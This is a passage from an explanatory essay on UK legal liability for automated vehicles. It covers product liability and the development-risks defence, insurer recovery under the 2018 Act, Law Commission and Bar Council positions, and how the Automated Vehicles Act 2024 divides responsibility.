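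The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles Consultation Paper 3* (2022) records similar concerns from the International Underwriting Association, which represents insurers in the London market. The association thought that the 1987 Act dealt only with physical products that do not change. When updates can alter a product, it is harder to identify when a defect arose, and therefore the date at which scientific knowledge should be assessed.

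### Who bears the cost of an undiscoverable defect

The 2018 Act makes the insurer pay the victim regardless of what anyone could have known about the software, so the insurer cannot use the development-risks defence against the victim. The manufacturer can still use it against the insurer, because the insurer takes over the victim's claim subject to that defence.

An insurer might pay £2 million to a cyclist injured because of a defect that no existing test could have found. If the manufacturer proves the development-risks defence, the insurer recovers nothing under the 1987 Act. A negligence claim is also unlikely to succeed, because a manufacturer is not careless for failing to prevent a danger that nobody could have discovered. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which the Ministry of Justice backs, considers the common law flexible enough to deal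 with harm from AI. But courts would have to extend negligence considerably to hold a company liable for an undiscoverable fault.

Insurers should arguably bear the cost, since they can spread it across many policyholders. But an insurer cannot easily price a danger that scientists have not yet identified, and thousands of cars running the same software may share it. The manufacturer also has more control over research and testing, so making it pay would give it a stronger reason to look for unknown faults. The usual reply is that unlimited liability for unknown dangers would discourage companies from selling new technology, including technology that might save lives.

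In the 2018 talk, Glassbrook spoke more generally about unknown dangers, saying that the law had usually avoided finding people at fault for what they could not reasonably have known. But Glassbrook saw "powerful arguments in the other direction", because protective laws that come after the event come "at the cost of much suffering beforehand". The remark was about the need to prepare laws before the technology arrived. Glassbrook did not discuss the development-risks defence.

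### The debate over reform

The Law Commissions first asked in 2018 whether product liability law needed a review for defective software in automated vehicles. Grolman reports that 53 of the 87 respondents (61%) said yes. The Commissions still left the matter out of their vehicle project because they thought any review should cover software generally. Grolman called this a missed opportunity because automated vehicles would have made an excellent case study.

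The Commissions proposed a separate, general review in their third consultation, and 42 of 60 respondents agreed, including the Bar Council, which pointed out that many of the same problems arise with medical AI. The law firm Shoosmiths thought that a special regime for vehicles would create harmful inconsistency in an area of law that depends heavily on consumers' expectations.

The IFoA, the actuaries' professional body, took a similar view in *Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission Consultation Paper 3* (2021). It opposed different product liability rules for automated vehicles unless someone could show that the vehicles were fundamentally different from other products. It was open to one extension of the 1987 Act, to cover damage to company-owned vehicles, because their owners might otherwise go without compensation.

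The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission recorded that other respondents feared a general review of product liability law would "kick the issue into the long grass". The law firm DAC Beachcroft warned that insurance for self-driving cars might become unaffordable if existing product liability law could not deal with them. The Law Commission did not publish its consultation paper on product liability until October 2026, more than five years after the third consultation on automated vehicles closed.

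Bevan was more concerned about people whom the 2018 Act leaves out. A person injured by a car with driver assistance or conditional automation may have to take on an international company without an insurer's money or expertise. Bevan proposed either reforming the 1987 Act or extending the 2018 Act to cover these cars. Bevan thought insurers could protect themselves by contract, offering lower premiums to manufacturers that promised to reimburse them. The Motor Insurers' Bureau might coordinate claims against manufacturers that did not.

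A manufacturer's contractual promise to reimburse the insurer could avoid the difficulties with products, defects and undiscoverable risks, but the insurer would need enough bargaining power to obtain it. The insurer NFU Mutual told the Law Commissions that manufacturers had "war-chests" for defending claims that might damage their brands, and that smaller insurers might be unable to afford to sue. A small insurer that cannot credibly threaten to sue may also struggle to negotiate a favourable contract.

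### The position in December 2026

The 1987 Act still governs these claims. Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that the Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025, which began a wider reform of product safety law, did not change the rules on strict liability. The Law Commission's later *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) include the definition of "product" among the issues for review, including whether it should cover software with no physical carrier.

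In its current consultation, the Law Commission provisionally proposes to treat software and AI systems as products, whether supplied on a physical medium or by download. This would remove the grey area the Bar Council identified and make it much easier to treat a faulty update as a product with its own date of supply. The Commission also proposes a clearer framework for deciding what is defective. In cases of exceptional evidential difficulty, it would introduce a presumption of defect that the manufacturer could rebut, and a "risk-sharing mechanism". The presumption might help an insurer when neither side can explain a decision by the driving software.

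The Commission would keep the existing defences but adapt them to digital products. If the development-risks defence survives in substance, insurers will continue to pay for defects nobody could have discovered. The law firm Freshfields had warned the Commission that overly dramatic reforms in favour of claimants would burden businesses and make the United Kingdom less attractive for investment and innovation.

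The European Union has already changed its law, though the change does not bind Great Britain. Arnold & Porter's *Is change on the horizon for the UK product liability regime* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to implement the new Product Liability Directive. According to the law firm Weightmans, the directive treats software, updates and AI as products, but applies only to products that reach the market after that date. It presumes a defect in some cases, such as when a manufacturer fails to disclose relevant information or the product obviously malfunctions.

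Under the directive, a manufacturer also cannot escape liability by showing that the car was safe when sold if the defect came from an update within the manufacturer's control. The development-risks defence survives, although member states may exclude it in some circumstances. In applying it, the court must consider scientific knowledge throughout the period in which the manufacturer controlled the product. A manufacturer in the EU therefore could not rely on the state of scientific knowledge in 2027 to defend the car that became dangerous after its 2030 update.

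## Who should answer for automated driving

Suppose a driverless taxi runs a red light and hits a cyclist. The taxi's insurer pays the cyclist under the 2018 Act. The insurer must prove negligence or a defect to recover the money from the company that wrote the driving software. Once the 2024 Act is fully in force, a regulator will also be able to fine the company behind the system or suspend the taxi's authorisation, even if the taxi hit nobody. The fine won't reimburse the insurer. Paying the victim, bearing the final cost and answering to a regulator or criminal court are therefore separate responsibilities that may fall on different parties.

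### When a person must watch the road

Responsibility is hardest to assign when a person and the software share the driving. In 2018 the Law Commissions proposed that a user-in-charge should not be responsible for how the vehicle drives while the system is properly engaged. Glassbrook and colleagues found this simplicity attractive because accidents could then be divided into "user-caused" ones, covered by negligence law, and "vehicle-caused" ones, covered by product liability. They thought the division would work at Levels 4 and 5, where the system needs no monitoring.

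They considered it inappropriate at Level 3. They assumed that a person must monitor the car at all times at that level, and argued that a court should be able to examine whether the person did so. Users who could never be blamed might also become complacent. The SAE definition requires less of a Level 3 user than the book assumed, so the argument now fits best where a person must watch the road, as in London's first robotaxis.

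The book predicted that courts would be unlikely to excuse a user who answered a text message, and would probably not excuse one who was watching the road but had lost focus. Accepting that users will reasonably lose focus would mean accepting that these cars are unsafe for general use. But the book also says that it is hard to concentrate while a car drives itself, so courts might demand more attention than many people can give. It suggests that manufacturers may need to help by fitting regular alerts.

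In the book's lane-change example, the user either trusts the car and hits a red car, or takes over and is hit by a blue one. Either choice can look careless in hindsight. The user has some reason to trust the car, because the seller has said that such cars can communicate with each other and the red car may be one of them. In dense fog, the car's sensors might also be more reliable than the user's eyes. Even if the user should have taken over, it might have been too late to prevent the collision.

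In another example, a Level 3 car begins to overtake a cyclist on a country lane, and the cyclist veers into its path. The user grabs the wheel and steers away, but a car coming too fast round a bend hits the Level 3 car head-on. The possible defendants are the user, the cyclist, the manufacturer and the oncoming driver, and the book adds that garages which worked on the software may also be involved. A judge would have to decide how much each contributed. Even if the car were on the 2018 Act's list, its insurer could argue that the car stopped driving itself when the user took the wheel.

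The book also gives reasons not to expect people to intervene at all. If automation is meant to remove human error, it makes little sense to have humans second-guess the car, often out of mistrust and with less information than its sensors provide. People who rely on the system will also lose driving skill, and new drivers may never fully develop it, yet they would have to take over in emergencies, when they need it most.

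Early automated driving systems will make mistakes, and many people would find it unacceptable to forbid a person from intervening to prevent a crash. The book does not settle whether to allow intervention, but it suggests that unreliable technology combined with poor human intervention might justify banning Level 3 cars from public roads.

### Ford's hands-free system

Glassbrook discussed Ford's hands-free technology in the Institute of the Motor Industry's *Big interview*, published after the Department for Transport approved the technology. The driver may let go of the steering wheel on a motorway but must keep watching the road. Glassbrook explained that the car did not appear to be an automated vehicle under the 2018 Act, because the minister had not listed it and the driver seemed to need to monitor it. The driver therefore remains responsible. If the software contributes to a crash,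 the driver's insurer cannot use the Act's recovery right and would have to seek a contribution from the manufacturer under the ordinary law.

Glassbrook called giving up physical control of the steering "a profound step". The legal standard of driving has hardly changed since *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), in which the Court of Appeal held a learner to the same standard as an experienced driver. Glassbrook summarised it as the standard of the reasonably prudent human driver, and was surprised that the spread of cruise control had not led to a more specific standard. A court may now have to decide how much attention a driver must pay with both hands off the wheel.

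Glassbrook wanted official guidance updated for hands-free driving. Rule 150 of the Highway Code tells drivers in general terms not to let assistance systems distract them, which Glassbrook suggested might be too vague for hands-free driving. Rule 160 tells drivers to keep both hands on the wheel and would presumably need revision. Glassbrook also wanted better information for people other than drivers, including the police and the National Highways officers who attend collisions.

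The Bar Council raised the problem of training in 2021, when it noted that driving was changing from controlling a vehicle to supervising one. Respondents to an earlier consultation had strongly supported training for this but disagreed about whether manufacturers, insurers or someone else should provide it.

### What the Bar Council wanted from the law

The Law Commissions asked whether an automated vehicle should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through fault, or safer overall than the average driver. The Bar Council chose the competent and careful driver. It argued that the public must understand the standard expected of those responsible for a vehicle's movements. It called reasonably careful driving "a cogent and familiar idea" and said people were less likely to understand or trust laws based on many technical criteria.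 It accepted that full automation might eventually change the logic of a system based on fault.

The Bar Council acknowledged that judging a machine by a human standard has a drawback, because requiring a car to explain its decisions in human terms might prevent it from driving better than a human. It wanted manufacturers to include systems that explain the car's decisions where this would not reduce safety.

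The Bar Council accepted that a self-driving car may demand that its user take over, but thought the law should not permit a system that the user cannot switch off reasonably safely. It broadly agreed that a user-in-charge should not be prosecuted for how the car drives while the system is engaged. The user would remain responsible for matters such as insurance, roadworthiness, parking and children's seatbelts. Under the Law Commissions' proposal, the user would become the driver again when the time allowed for taking over ran out, whether or not they had touched the controls. The Bar Council saw the logic but pointed out that civil liability might begin sooner. For example, a car might give its user ten seconds to take over, and after three the user might see a stationary lorry ahead and do nothing. The Bar Council thought the courts might have to decide whether the remaining seven seconds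 would protect that user from a negligence claim.

The Bar Council was more generous to users who do take over. The Law Commissions had proposed a defence to criminal charges where a competent and careful driver "could not have avoided the offence". The Bar Council thought this too harsh, because one careful driver might avoid a collision that another would not. It wanted to place a "very heavy burden" on the automated system not to create dangerous situations, and to give wide latitude to the human who has to deal with them. It also argued that, at least in the early years, deciding to take over should never in itself be a crime. That would protect the user in the blue-car example from prosecution for choosing to intervene, but not from a claim by the other driver.

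The Bar Council supported new offences for the company behind the system if it withheld safety information from the regulator or gave it misleading information. Senior managers could also be guilty, but not junior employees. The Bar Council agreed that the regulator should have a range of sanctions, from warnings to withdrawal of authorisation. But it doubted that the public would accept it if managers who contributed to a death by cutting corners to save money only had to meet the victim's relatives to discuss improvements.

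The Law Commissions proposed a more serious offence if the false or missing information increased the risk of a certain type of incident, and an incident of that type then killed or seriously injured someone. The Bar Council objected that this could punish a company severely for a death it had probably not caused. One alternative was to apply the severe penalty whenever a company increased the risk, unless the company could prove that no harm had resulted. This would tie the punishment to the risk the company took and still spare a company that was lucky enough to cause no harm, though it may look harsher than the Commissions' proposal.

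The Bar Council agreed that a licensed operator should supervise, maintain and insure any vehicle without a user-in-charge, install safety-critical updates and report accidents. It noted that people often ride private e-scooters illegally, and suggested that the MOT, the annual roadworthiness test, include a check for a valid contract with an operator. It did not think the 2018 Act's definition of "driving itself" could easily cover everything from remotely supervised taxis to small delivery robots, and provisionally preferred separate rules for them.

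### How the 2024 Act divides responsibility

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* follows much of this scheme. Under section 1, a vehicle can pass the self-driving test only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it "with a view to immediate intervention". Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK* concludes that "hands off, eyes on" steering should not pass. A person who has to watch the road therefore remains the driver, and a court can examine how well they watched, as recommended in the 2019 book.

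Each authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, the company with general responsibility for making sure the vehicle continues to pass the test. The company must be of good repute and good financial standing, and will appear on a public register. The government may suspend or withdraw the authorisation if the vehicle commits a traffic infraction. A vehicle with no user-in-charge also needs a licensed operator, which is responsible for detecting and dealing with problems during the journey.

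The user-in-charge is immune from criminal liability for how the car drives itself. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) add that the user must stay awake and in the driving seat, and must not use a mobile phone. The immunity does not cover civil claims, so the Bar Council's question about a user who ignores an obvious danger remains open.

The Act reduces the risk of sudden handovers. If a car must be able to demand that its user take over, the government must set requirements designed to give the user enough time to do so. The car must continue to drive safely during that time and cope safely if the user does nothing. But the immunity depends on the authorisation. If the government suspends it, perhaps because of a fault for which the company is responsible, the person in the driving seat loses the immunity. The Act therefore requires measures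 to reduce the chance that people will unknowingly use a suspended system.

Glassbrook has continued to write about the Act on AEVlaw.com, the blog of Temple Garden Chambers. The chambers' *Automated and Electric Vehicles* lists an article he wrote with Northey on the Act's background and next steps (May 2024), one on when it would take effect (April 2025), and one on its implementation and the description of automated vehicles as robots (January 2026).

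### Why the company does not automatically owe damages

Some commentary on the 2024 Act treats the company's responsibility to the regulator as if it were liability to the victim. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act* describes the new legal actors as "liable for accidents and driving offences" in certain circumstances. A lawyer quoted in Insurance Business' *Who pays when no-one drives?* says liability "will now attach" to them. According to HCR Law's *Emerging litigation liabilities the driverless London cab*, liability shifts to the manufacturer or operator when a vehicle drives without a driver.

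This is misleading if it means that these companies must compensate the victim. The 2024 Act gives the regulator powers over them but gives injured people no new claim for damages. Its "civil sanctions" are penalties and orders that the regulator can impose without a criminal trial. A redress order comes closest to compensation, but it is made by the regulator and is not something the victim can sue for. The Law Commission's *Legal reforms to allow safe introduction of automated vehicles announced* was more precise in 2022, saying that the company would face "regulatory sanctions if anything goes wrong".

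HCR Law's *Introduction of driverless vehicles* (2026) confirms that the 2018 Act's civil liability provisions will remain, so the insurer still pays first and must prove its own case against the company. The company's duties under the 2024 Act are unlikely to give the insurer a new ground to sue. English courts allow a claim for breach of a statutory duty only if Parliament intended one. That intention would be hard to show here, because the 2024 Act has a separate system of penalties and leaves compensation to the 2018 Act.

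The company that answers to the regulator may not be the producer under the 1987 Act. For example, a software developer might obtain the authorisation for a car that another company built. If a manufacturing defect made the brakes fail, the regulator might question the developer while the insurer sued the carmaker.

Regulation could still help an insurer in practice. The register will identify one company to approach, and the requirement of good financial standing makes it more likely that this company can pay. A breach of safety requirements might also be useful evidence of negligence. The official safety inspectors will be less help in proving fault, because they investigate to prevent future accidents, not to establish blame or liability.

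### Proving that the car was driving itself

The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers, which represents lawyers who act for injured people, objects that the victim must still prove that the vehicle was driving itself. A pedestrian knocked down at a crossing is unlikely to know whether a person or the software was in control, and the evidence may be in data the company holds.

The objection is strongest when someone was in the driving seat. That person has a reason to blame the software, while the insurer may argue that the person was driving and did nothing careless. The victim can claim both under the 2018 Act and in negligence, but could lose both claims without the data. An empty car is less difficult, unless someone might have been driving it remotely.

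The user-in-charge has a similar problem. Stewarts' *Automated vehicles lessons for personal injury practitioners* questions how users will claim their immunity when the vehicle holds the information that would clear them.

The Bar Council agreed in 2021 that self-driving cars should record when and where the system is switched on and off. Under the 2024 Act, the authorisation must make it possible to tell which automated feature, if any, is engaged at any moment. This should produce clearer evidence, but does not give the victim a copy of the record. Parliament could deal with the objection more directly by presuming that an authorised car was driving itself unless the insurer proved otherwise. The insurer can usually obtain the data more easily than a pedestrian can.

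### What is in force in December 2026

Most of this framework is not yet operating. The first six parts of the 2024 Act take effect only when the government makes regulations to start them. The government can't authorise any vehicle under the Act until both Houses of Parliament approve a statement of safety principles, and Simmons & Simmons report that consultation on the draft ran until 9 September 2026. HCR Law expects the implementation programme to be in place only in late 2027. Until the relevant provisions start, there are no authorised self-driving entities and users-in-charge have no immunity under the Act. If the minister listed a car under the 2018 Act before then, its insurer would be liable to victims, but the person in the driving seat could still be prosecuted.

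From 7 January 2027, businesses will not be allowed to describe a car to British consumers as "self-driving" or "driverless" unless the government has listed or authorised it. This partly addresses Glassbrook's concern that the media had reported Ford's system as driverless, although the rules cover marketing, not journalism.

Part 5, the main part already in force, took effect on 15 May 2026 and lets the government grant permits for automated taxi and bus services. The minister Simon Lightwood had told Parliament, in a statement published as *Automated passenger services permitting scheme*, that the safety of these services would be "independently assessed, monitored and enforced". But Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93* shows that section 84, on civil sanctions for breaking the permit rules, did not take effect with the rest. In early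 September, Popa reported that no operator had yet used the permit route.
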